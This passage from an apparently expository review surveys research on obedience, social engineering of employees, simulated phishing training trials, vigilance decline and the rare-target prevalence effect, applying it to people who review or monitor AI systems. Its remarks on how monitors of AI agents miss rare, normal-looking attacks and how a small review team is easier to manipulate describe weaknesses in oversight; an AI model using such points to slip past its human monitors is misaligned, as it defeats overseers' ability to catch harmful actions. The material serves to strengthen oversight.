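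The version in which another person gave the shocks fits this account. Participants only read out the word pairs, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end, the highest figure in the table. Milgram suggested that this arrangement is dangerously typical of complex societies. It is also common in work around AI systems. A reviewer approves a change that someone else will release, and an evaluator signs a finding that managers will use to decide on a launch. Both can reasonably feel that someone else makes the real decision.

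Manners also played a part. Milgram observed that participants feared seeming arrogant or rude if they stopped, and that some did not want to hurt the experimenter's feelings. This would explain why the experimenter lost so much of his power when he left the room and gave orders by telephone, since it is easier to be rude to someone who is not there.

The psychologists Alex Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who led *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people do harm because they believe in the project and want it to succeed. In remarks that the University of Queensland published in 2014, Alex Haslam said people in such experiments make active choices in response to goals they consider valuable. In an earlier essay, which PsyPost summarised in *Human obedience* (2012), the two argue that these acts involve enthusiasm as well as obedience.

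Some of Milgram's participants sound like this. One said he had gone on "in the interest of science", and another told the experimenter he was honoured to have helped. A third, after seeing the two other teachers walk out, felt a special duty to finish because the research would otherwise take much longer. Participants' responses to the prods offer further support. Burger and two colleagues later reviewed what participants in the 2009 replication had said and done, and found that the last prod, the one most like a plain order, was the least effective. It should have been the most effective if people were simply obeying.

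Reicher, Alex Haslam and a colleague also asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter or the learner in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment. Obedience tended to be higher in versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. This evidence is limited because the social psychologists probably knew how the main versions turned out.

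Other participants sound as if they were under pressure. One man who went to 450 volts said that he had wanted to stop but the experimenter would not let him. Nick Haslam and colleagues also found that explicit instructions had the largest effect of any feature they examined, and that hardly anyone reached the maximum without them. This does not settle the dispute, because a participant who believed in the research would have had no reason to give severe shocks unless somebody told him that the research needed them. Nick Haslam and colleagues take no side. They found eight features that independently affected obedience, and doubt that any single account can easily explain them all.

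The two readings suggest that gatekeepers face different threats. If people respond to rank, the dangerous caller is one who poses as a director and gives orders, but if they respond to a shared cause, it is one who talks about the launch the whole team has worked for or the customers who have lost service. Haslam and Reicher's account would predict that an employee who cares about AI safety might be more willing than most to bend a rule for what seems to be an urgent safety test, though nobody has tested this on AI staff.

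### Strangers asking employees for their keys

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) report testing social engineering on fellow employees of the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty-one people playing the role of attackers visited the offices of 118 employees and asked for their office keys. A randomly chosen half of the employees had earlier been warned about social engineering, and 37.0% of them handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of those who had not been warned. According to the University of Twente, employees often handed over their whole bunch of keys, including those to their home and car.

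The researchers also told half of the visitors to use authority when they asked, and found that it made no significant difference. Jan-Willem Bullée's later thesis draws on larger samples, and the University of Twente's summary of it, *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017), also reports no effect of authority. This is surprising given Milgram's results. One possible reason is that most unwarned employees gave a stranger their keys, so a claim to authority had little resistance to overcome. This explanation fits truth-default theory.

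With only about 59 people approached in each way, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of 10 or even 15 percentage points. However, a much larger study, summarised in CybSafe's research library, sent nine simulated spear phishing emails to 62,000 employees and found that people were more likely to click when the message contained cues of authority. But nine emails differ in many ways besides authority, so this study isolates the effect of authority less well than the Twente experiment.

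Experimenters may also have focused on the wrong part of authority. Haslam and colleagues found that prestige mattered less in Milgram's data than textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants still obeyed fully, and the setting had no significant effect after adjustment for other features. When the experimenter put a fellow teacher with no scientific standing in charge, 11 of 20 participants went to the maximum shock. Clear instructions had a strong effect whoever gave them. If the same holds at work, an attacker would gain more from knowing exactly what to ask for than from claiming an impressive title.

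### Warnings that fade

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues report a second experiment in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*. Four students telephoned 48 Twente researchers, told them that something was wrong with their computers, and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Either one or two weeks earlier, the experimenters had sent some departments a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests.

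Twelve of the 26 employees who received no warning ran the program (46%). Only 1 of the 11 warned a week earlier did so (9%), but 6 of the 11 warned two weeks earlier did (55%). Bullée and colleagues conclude that warning campaigns work only for a short time.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In a group of 11, one person accounts for nine percentage points. The one-week group differed significantly from the other two in the researchers' test, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives p-values of about 6% for both differences, just above the usual 5% threshold.

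The experiment also counted employees who could not recall the warning as unwarned. This probably explains why the unwarned group has more than half of the participants, although the plan was to leave only about a third without a warning. The warned groups therefore contain only people who remembered the leaflet, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Because the figures apply to employees who read and remember a warning, a company that sends out a leaflet should expect a smaller effect. Forgetting cannot explain the two-week result, since everyone in that group still remembered the warning. They apparently did not connect it with the call they were taking, as we would expect from truth-default theory.

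Neither Twente experiment tested people whose job is to guard something. The telephone study called only researchers at one campus, who had little reason to expect an attack. It left out professors, secretaries and support staff. A help-desk attendant handles many more requests and should know the procedures better, but is also there to help people and cannot treat an unexpected call as strange.

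### Which disguise worked on the telephone

The largest experiment of this kind took place at Arizona State University in 2017. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues had a machine dial 3,000 work telephones and play a recorded message. The message said either that the employee had a tax problem or refund, or that the university was withholding their pay or giving them a bonus. It then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers split the telephones into ten groups of 300 and varied the caller's number, voice, accent and story across the groups.

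148 people entered at least one digit. The researchers subtracted 37 who said afterwards that the call had not convinced them, leaving 111 people, or 3.7%, whom they call possibly tricked. This is far lower than the Twente figures, but most of the calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who heard the message and pressed a key to continue, more than half entered digits, even though the recording could not answer questions or respond to doubts.

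The researchers' tests do not support the claim in their paper's summary that a falsified caller ID is the key factor. Two groups of 300 people heard the same message about withheld pay, and one group also saw the name of a plausible but invented university department on the phone's screen. In that group 31 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No caller ID was falsified, because the researchers had asked the university's telephone office to add the department to its directory.

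The organisation the caller claimed to represent clearly mattered. Messages that appeared to come from inside the university tricked 39 of 600 people, while similar messages claiming to be from the tax authority tricked 3 of 600. The phone numbers might explain some of the gap, since the university calls came from a local number and the tax calls from a Washington one. But when the tax message also came from a local number, it tricked only 6 of 300 people, compared with 21 of 300 for the message about withheld pay. A toll-free number made the tax message somewhat more convincing. Whether the caller used fear or the promise of a reward made no clear difference.

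The employees' explanations suggest why the tax story failed. Most of those who explained why they had not believed it said that the tax authority does not make such calls, or that they already knew about the scam, which had received a lot of press coverage. Far fewer people would have known how an obscure payroll office contacts staff. So the result may reflect how much employees knew about a particular story as well as how much they trust their employer. Either way, a company whose staff don't know its procedures is vulnerable, because an attacker can invent a department and nobody will know that it does not exist.

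A caller the target actually knows may succeed more often. Tu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which female employees phoned 50 coworkers who knew them and got online banking usernames and passwords from 32%. The experiment had no comparison group of strangers, but this is a high rate for information that most people know they should keep secret. It supports treating insiders as a separate and more serious threat.

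### The ethics of deceiving employees

None of these studies would have worked if participants had known what was being tested, but the deception had drawbacks. Milgram introduced each participant to the unharmed learner afterwards and tried to ease any distress. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, scholars who later studied his archives found that he had explained less to participants, and upset them more, than his publications suggested.

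The field experiments caused milder distress but raise a further problem because the participants had not volunteered. Milgram's men had at least agreed to take part in a study. The employees at Arizona State were at work when they heard that their pay was at risk, and they found out about the research only if they stayed on the line. An ethics board had approved the plan. After employees complained, the board paused the calls for about 12 hours, reviewed the complaints, and allowed the study to finish.

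Ethical limits also shaped the results. Tu and colleagues recorded only that someone had pressed a digit, so they could not tell real numbers from fake ones. The human resources department refused to let them use its name, so they made one up. At Twente, the students revealed the experiment at the end of each call and asked the employee to keep it secret from colleagues. This kept word of the experiment from affecting later calls, but it also removed one of an organisation's best defences, employees warning each other.

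At Arizona State, nobody could prevent staff from warning each other. Staff at the journalism school spotted the calls less than three hours after they began, and within another two hours the school had emailed a warning to all its staff. It did not tell the university's help desk, which knew about the study and was waiting for reports. The school made up less than 2% of the sample, so its warning had no visible effect on the results. In a real attack, the same email would have protected only the journalism school, because the rest of the university would not have been told.

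### What people expect of themselves

People who read a description of these experiments usually expect much less compliance than the researchers found. Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict how many of 100 Americans would go to 450 volts, and their average answer was about one. He also asked 40 adults how they would behave, and all said they would stop before the end. Most nurses who heard about Hofling's situation said they would refuse the order. In a survey of Dutch academics that Bullée describes in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, nobody said they would install software for an unknown caller, and only 3% said they would give a stranger their office key.

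The people who made these predictions did not take part in the experiments, so the gap does not prove that any individual was wrong about themselves. But the gap is too large and too consistent to be explained only by differences between the two groups. People who read a description of an experiment also learn that the request is a trap, which the participants didn't know.

Bullée also blames optimism. Employees who think attackers will pick someone else, and that they would resist better than most, can easily decide security training is meant for other people. The same overconfidence makes a questionnaire a poor test of how a help desk would respond to an attack. To find out, a company has to send its staff a deceptive request, most cheaply by email.

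## Simulated phishing and trials of staff training

In simulated phishing, an organisation sends its employees harmless messages that imitate real attacks, such as a notice about a suspended account. Software records who clicks the link, types in a password or reports the message to the security team. In most programmes, an employee who falls for the message immediately sees a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. This is called embedded training, and its designers reasoned that people learn best right after an error.

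Several large trials have tested this practice since 2019. Most of those with an untrained comparison group found little or no benefit from the lessons, although one also found that employees can be very useful by reporting attacks.

### Why a falling click rate can mislead

The click rate in a simulated phishing test depends heavily on the lure, meaning the story the message tells, so a falling click rate does not by itself show that training works. In a trial at an American hospital system, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. Even a message on a topic similar to vacation, enrolling for benefits, attracted only 7.6%. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation message in January and the password message in December, its click rate would have fallen by 94% even if no one had learned anything.

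One partial solution is to rate the lures. The NIST Phish Scale scores a message by how many visible clues give it away and how well its story fits the recipient's usual work. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, found that 7.0% of employees at a financial technology firm clicked on lures rated easy, 8.7% on medium ones and 15.0% on hard ones. The scale evidently measures real differences between lures, but three grades cannot capture all of them. A better solution is a control group of employees who receive the same lures over the same period but no training. If their click rate falls as much as that of the trained employees, the training did not cause the drop.

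### The hospital trial

The hospital trial is the most thorough of these studies. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The campaigns used ten lures and reached 19,789 employees. The US health department recommends monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations.

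The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. Members of the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw only an error page. Of the four training groups, two got a page to read and two got an interactive exercise with questions. Within each pair, one group received general advice and the other received advice about the email they had clicked on. The hospital also varied the order of the emails within every group, so that no group had an easier year than another.

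Training hospital employees reduced their odds of clicking by 9.5% and their click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With so many participants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would hardly matter to an attacker. In the control group, 31.0% clicked on the vacation lure, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% in each of the trained groups.

Embedded training also misses most of the people who need it, because only those who click see the lesson. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who passed seven tests before failing the last.

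Employees who did see a lesson mostly ignored it, since they had work to do and could close the page. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. Fatigue from repeated lessons does not seem to be the reason, because employees completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones.

The most encouraging result is that employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't complete it. However, employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that if finishing were only a sign of carefulness, employees who finished the page of text should also have done better than those who didn't, but they did not. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because employees had to answer every question to finish the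 exercise and only had to click a button to finish the text, so finishing the exercise may be a better sign of carefulness. A trial could test whether the exercise itself helps by requiring a random group to finish it.

The hospital also requires a longer security course every year. Employees take it at different times, so the researchers could compare people who had just completed it with people who had last taken it many months earlier. They found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. Without a group that had never taken the course, this comparison would miss a benefit that never faded. But a permanent benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that people lose what they learn from security training within months.

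### Lessons that backfire and reminders that help

Embedded training may even do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial with 14,733 employees of a company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Each participant received up to eight simulated phishing emails. If a participant fell for one, for example by entering a password, a random half of the participants saw a training page, which they could read or ignore. The half with training clicked 3,593 times, or on about 6.1% of messages, and the other half clicked 3,087 times, or on about 5.2%.

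A false sense of security may explain the difference. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, so these figures are rough. But some employees interviewed for a later study had mistaken a test for a real attack and thought the training page was a security feature that had protected them.

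That later study, Lain, Jost and colleagues' *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), investigated which part of embedded training helps when the training works. The researchers divided 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company into nine groups and sent each employee three test emails over six weeks. In one group, employees who fell for a test saw the usual lesson. In another, they received no lesson at first, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. In a third, they received nothing and never learned that they had failed.

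Among employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of those who heard nothing fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who received the warning. These percentages represent only about ten, one and two people. However, the warning group also clicked significantly less than the lesson group. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the lesson's content adds little.

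Their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost none had read the training page, either because they were busy or already knew they had failed a test and saw no need to know more. One employee who did read it recognised all the rules, yet had fallen for all three emails. The problem seems to have been inattention rather than lack of knowledge. But no group received only a reminder. The warning also included a threat and went to the employee's manager, either of which could have made people more careful.

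The other variations made little difference. A lesson delivered the next day worked about as well as an immediate one. Compulsory training did not measurably help people who had failed twice, though there were few of them. The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email. This did not increase reporting, and one employee objected to rewarding people for doing the right thing.

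If training works by reminding staff, it should help most soon after a reminder, and the three trials fit this pattern. The Swiss trial sent test emails roughly every two weeks and found a clear benefit. The hospital trial sent them monthly and found a small benefit, and the 15-month trial sent them about every two months and found none. The effect of the warnings in the Twente telephone experiment also seemed to wear off within two weeks. But these studies differed in many other ways, so establishing that the interval matters would take a trial that varies nothing else.

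### Two opposite conclusions from 2025

Rozema and Davis randomly assigned employees at the financial technology firm to three groups. One watched 15 short videos and took a quiz, another did the same plus practical exercises in spotting phishing, and the third received no training until after the study. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one test email within three months. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones, a difference well within the range of chance.

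The title overstates this result. Regulations required the firm to train most of its staff, so the untrained group had only 462 people, and the margin of error on the difference in click rates is nearly three percentage points either way. The trial would probably have missed a reduction as large as the one training produced at the hospital. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because each group had about 6,000 people. Their click rates were 10.6% with videos alone and 10.4% with the exercises added, so the exercises made a difference of about one percentage point at most.

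Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). They spent a year following more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by the same European group. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months, which the researchers attribute to the compulsory training.

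The study had no untrained group, so other explanations remain possible. The lures changed during the year, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. The lowest failure rate came in August, when many employees were on holiday. Recent hires, who made up less than 10% of staff during hiring periods, accounted for about a quarter of failures, so the overall rate also depended on when people joined.

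Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once did not fail again. This is not strong evidence that training works, because in the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the employees who clicked on one test never clicked on another, even though half of the participants had no training. Most people who make this mistake do not repeat it within a year or so, whether or not their employer trains them.

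### Does clicking once make people click again?

Some employees click repeatedly, and companies often send them for more training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), examines why they keep clicking. It covers 19,341 staff and faculty at an American university over 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

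There are two possible reasons for this gap. The first is that some people click more often than others to begin with. Suppose an invoice clerk opens attachments from strangers all day and clicks on one test in five, while a librarian clicks on one in 20. The people who clicked last month will include more clerks than librarians, so they will be more likely than others to click next month, even if clicking changed nobody. The second is that clicking changes people. They might learn from the lesson and become more careful, or notice that nothing bad happened and become less careful.

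To separate these, Hydari and colleagues used each employee's record, including their response to their first test, to estimate how likely that person was to click in general. They also adjusted for how people's earlier clicks and reports affected who saw a lesson. They estimate that having just clicked raises the chance of clicking on the next test by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The rest of the gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skills.

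Hydari and colleagues say that most repeat clicking comes from these lasting differences. The differences account for nearly 90% of the unadjusted effect under their lower estimate, but only about 40% under their higher one. Under both estimates, people who clicked and saw a lesson became slightly more likely to click again. The lesson did not necessarily cause this increase, because everyone who clicked saw one and the two effects can't be separated. Clicking may have made people careless, and the lesson may have partly corrected this.

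The effect rose from about 4 percentage points when the next email shared no persuasion tactics with the previous one to about 11 when it used the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity. People may therefore be vulnerable to particular kinds of requests rather than to deception in general.

These results change what a company should do with its list of repeat clickers. If the list consists mainly of people whose work or habits expose them to phishing, another lesson is unlikely to help much. It would be better to change how they handle email or give them a login method that phishing cannot defeat.

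### Why reviews of the research find larger benefits

Reviews that combine many studies are more encouraging. In *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, Bullée and Junger (2020) pooled 37 results from 19 experiments with 23,146 participants in total. Koning and Bullée describe the average benefit as medium-sized. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive training and narrowly focused training worked best.

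Part of the difference comes from what researchers measure. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined a larger set of studies of cybersecurity training, expressing the benefits in standard deviations so that studies with different tests could be compared. The average benefit across all outcomes was 0.75, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. But 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions. For behaviour, the average was only 0.36, with a margin of error that included zero. The benefit at the hospital was smaller still, roughly 0.06 by a standard conversion. Employees can evidently learn the rules of safe email without following them when busy, as the Swiss interviews also suggest.

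The timing of the test also matters, because a quiz straight after a lesson measures what people remember while they are already thinking about phishing, whereas a real attack may arrive months later. Laboratory volunteers also pay more attention to the lesson. Participants in one early study cited by Ho and colleagues spent 15 minutes on training, while most hospital employees spent less than 10 seconds.

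Weak comparisons can inflate the benefit further. Some earlier workplace studies only tracked click rates over time, so they cannot show whether a change came from learning or from different lures. Bullée and Junger included only experiments, which should reduce this problem, but not every experiment compares trained employees with an untrained group under normal working conditions.

Publication bias probably adds to the gap. Researchers are less likely to write up a small study that finds no effect, and journals are less likely to accept it, so the published average tends to be too high. Large trials are less affected because their results are interesting whether or not they find an effect. The studies in the 2020 review averaged about 1,200 participants, and the hospital trial had nearly as many as all of them combined. How much publication bias affected the review is unclear.

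The review could still be right, because it covers many kinds of training, while the largest workplace trials mostly tested cheap, general lessons that employees could skip. Intensive training on a narrow task may well work better than a web page about phishing. But the workplace trials are the better guide for a company choosing a standard programme for thousands of employees.

### Employees as an alarm system

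The strongest argument for involving staff is that one alert employee can protect many others. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Employees reported at a steady rate throughout the trial. In its last five months, their reports pointed to 252 large real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

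Employees reported 7,191 real messages during the trial. Nearly half were harmless, and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted the reports first and left the security team with only about 1.5 decisions a day, so employees could report anything that looked slightly suspicious without overwhelming the team.

Only a small share of staff need to report a phishing email. At the financial technology firm, 9.6% of employees reported the test email. If an attacker sends the same message to 100 people and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly will. A report protects the others only if it reaches someone who can act for the whole organisation, which the journalism school's warning at Arizona State University did not.

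The chance that at least one recipient reports the message falls to about 41% if the attacker targets only five people, and to 10% if there is a single target. Someone trying to manipulate one code reviewer or one member of a small monitoring team would therefore be less likely to be reported.

An employee who falls for a phishing message can still limit the damage by reporting it before the attacker has made much use of a stolen password. In the 15-month trial, only 6% of those who fell for a test and saw no training page reported it immediately. Some of the others may never have realised they had been tricked.

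There is little evidence that ordinary training increases reporting. At the financial technology firm, 9.7% of trained employees reported the test email, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting. In the 15-month trial, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious message went on to report more. This comparison was not fully random, because only people who had made a correct report could receive this confirmation, but thanking people for a good report takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

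Warnings on suspicious emails had a much larger effect than lessons. In the same trial, employees clicked 3,964 times on test emails without a warning, 1,427 times on those with a short warning and 1,289 times on those with a detailed one. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the company put the warnings only on its own test messages. In normal use, warnings would also appear on some legitimate emails, and employees might learn to ignore them.

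### What better training might look like

Better lessons might still help. Hydari and colleagues compared the pages that employees saw after clicking. Clicking had little effect on later behaviour when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and almost none when it also told employees how to report suspicious messages. But the university did not assign these pages at random. The pages about emotions and shortcuts appeared only with emails that appealed to curiosity, so the kind of email could explain some of the difference.

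Koning and Bullée suggest borrowing deliberate practice from medicine, in which people repeat a skill and receive detailed feedback. Lain and colleagues propose replacing surprise tests with announced drills, which use emails labelled as tests, with a request to report them. They compare this to fire drills, which also began as surprise exercises. An announced drill cannot measure how many people would fall for an attack, but it can remind them of the danger and let them practice reporting without tricking anyone. CREST adds that repeating the same message can be counterproductive, so the material should change from time to time.

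For a help desk, the narrow focus that Bullée and Junger recommend could mean rehearsing a single task, such as checking a caller's identity before resetting a login. The large trials did not test this kind of training. They measured responses to emails written for many recipients, so they provide little evidence about telephone calls or messages that an AI system has tailored to one person.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to technical staff. Lain and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to software companies, whose employees know more about computers. But technical knowledge may not help much against a message that looks like part of the job. The most successful lure in the study by Tóth and colleagues imitated a notification from Jira, which software teams use to track their work, and told recipients that a colleague had mentioned them. It fooled 36%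 of recipients, though only two of the 30 groups received it.

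## Studies of monitoring, rare threats and trust in automation

The employees in the phishing trials received a few suspicious messages while doing other work, but some gatekeepers do little except watch. A baggage screener looks at one X-ray image after another, and a person monitoring AI agents reads logs and alerts that are nearly all harmless. An attacker can get past these people without contacting them, because they may miss an attack when they are tired, attacks are rare, software has indicated that nothing is wrong, or there is too much to read.

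### How attention declines over a watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small regular steps and responded whenever it made a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on keeping tank crews alert. In later studies the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

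An attacker therefore has little need to wait for the end of a shift, because a monitor who works without a break spends most of the shift in this weakened state.

Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or being told how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). In a later experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes also helped considerably. Rotating staff is therefore a better use of effort than reminding them to stay alert. American airport screeners were already limited to 30 minutes at the X-ray machine in 2015, although nobody seemed to know where that limit came from.

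Long practice can help too. In one experiment, people who had practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, performed steadily throughout the session. But automatic detection is easiest to learn when the target always looks the same, and a harmful action by an AI agent may look different every time.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 observers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. In a later experiment with simulated baggage, summarised in a presentation by the vision researcher Cain, volunteers missed about 20% of threats when half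 of the bags contained one and more than 40% when 2% did.

The rarity of targets affects experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied specialists reading mammograms in a working clinic, where cancer is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares their results with those of the 2005 volunteers. In both groups, misses rose and false alarms fell when targets were rare.

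Detection depends on how rare a particular kind of threat is, as well as on how rare threats are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in airport baggage. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A monitor who reliably catches common attacks may therefore still often miss unusual ones, and an average detection rate would hide this.

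The effect also occurs with email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants a simulated clerical job with 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant in that group faced only about three attacks, too few to conclude much about individuals, but the overall pattern matched the results of the visual experiments.

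Sawyer and Hancock call the result a prevalence paradox, because people become more likely to miss the attacks that get through as automated filters improve. Filters are still worth having. If a filter stops 19 attacks out of 20 and staff become twice as likely to miss the remaining one, the number of successful attacks still falls by 90%. But a company that tests its staff with a large share of attacks will overestimate how many they detect in normal work. An attacker benefits from striking rarely, and Sawyer and Hancock consider whether someone could deliberately create these conditions for an opponent's staff.

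### Do people see less or say yes less often?

In signal detection theory, a monitor might miss more threats because of lower sensitivity (being worse at telling threats from harmless items) or a higher threshold for raising the alarm.

Rarity seems to make observers more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' thresholds for reporting one were higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. These problems make the size of the effect much less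 certain than its direction.

Raising the threshold somewhat is reasonable when threats are rare, but like the help-desk attendant, people tend to give too little weight to the harm a miss can cause.

People also search less thoroughly as targets become rarer. In experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they looked at fewer objects in each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some tasks people also get into a rhythm of answering "no" and respond before they have finished looking. They therefore miss some threats because they stopped searching before seeing them, rather than because they saw and dismissed them.

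Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why detection declines during a watch. That year, one pair of researchers attributed the decline to a rising threshold for reporting a target, and another pair attributed it to falling sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these tasks raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. A higher threshold then reduces only correct detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. When they added harmless items that closely resembled the targets, responses to those items and the targets showed a change in threshold but no loss of sensitivity.

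A third possibility is that people's minds wander, so that they respond to nothing for short periods. When researchers reanalysed a large study to allow for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of falling sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think a loss of sensitivity shouldn't be ruled out entirely, and expect several causes to operate at once. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because a break can restore a person's attention but won't change their belief that threats are rare.

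### Inserted threats, feedback and second readers

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several methods that Wolfe and his colleagues tried for reducing the prevalence effect in the laboratory, including having two people search together, forcing people to respond more slowly, and mixing common targets with the rare ones. The only method that increased detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned after each response whether they had been right. False alarms also increased, as we would expect if the bursts lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target.

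The method also seems to work on professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new screeners on X-ray images of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners viewed five sets of images, and threats were common only in the fourth. They were better at detecting threats in that set and remained better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. During normal work, some airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener the result at once. A company could insert harmless fake incidents into the logs read by the people who monitor its AI.

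Feedback reduced the decline in attention in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made the prevalence effect larger. When threats are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless, so people learn to expect no threats. Feedback during a burst of inserted threats has the opposite effect. A company that tells monitors only how often they were right about ordinary traffic could therefore make them worse at catching attacks.

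Some experimenters have told people they had missed threats that did not exist. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that this works, as does motivating people through the task itself. False feedback would be hard to justify at work, since monitors who discovered it would have good reason to ignore genuine feedback.

Inserting tests may not work better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening. This is consistent with the failed attempt to have two people search together, because searching side by side is different from giving the same material a second reading.

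### What laboratory tasks leave out

Laboratory experiments isolate one cause at a time, but they use simple material. Anyone who is looking can recognize a double step of a pointer, whereas a reviewer may need to read an AI agent's log for several minutes to judge whether an action was harmful, and two experts might disagree. Klein and Feltmate describe a persistent tension between controlling an experiment and keeping it realistic. For instance, researchers design tasks that produce many false alarms so that they can measure sensitivity well, although people on a real watch raise few.

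Threats are also more common in the experiments than in real monitoring. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used rates between 2% and 5%, whereas the rates in cancer screening and airport security are well below 1%. Larger drops in prevalence produced larger shifts, so real monitors could perform worse than the laboratory figures suggest. But many experiments gave feedback after every item, which real monitors seldom get, and this would make the laboratory figures too pessimistic. These studies alone don't show which difference matters more.

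Nearly all of these studies also lack an adversary. The experimenter presents targets at random, but an attacker can choose the moment, imitate normal activity and try again after a failure.

### Covert tests of airport screeners

Airport security tests are harder because investigators pose as passengers and try to carry fake bombs and weapons through real checkpoints. Police Magazine (2007) reported that in 2006 tests, screeners missed 75% of fake bombs in 70 attempts at Los Angeles and 60% in 75 attempts at Chicago O'Hare.

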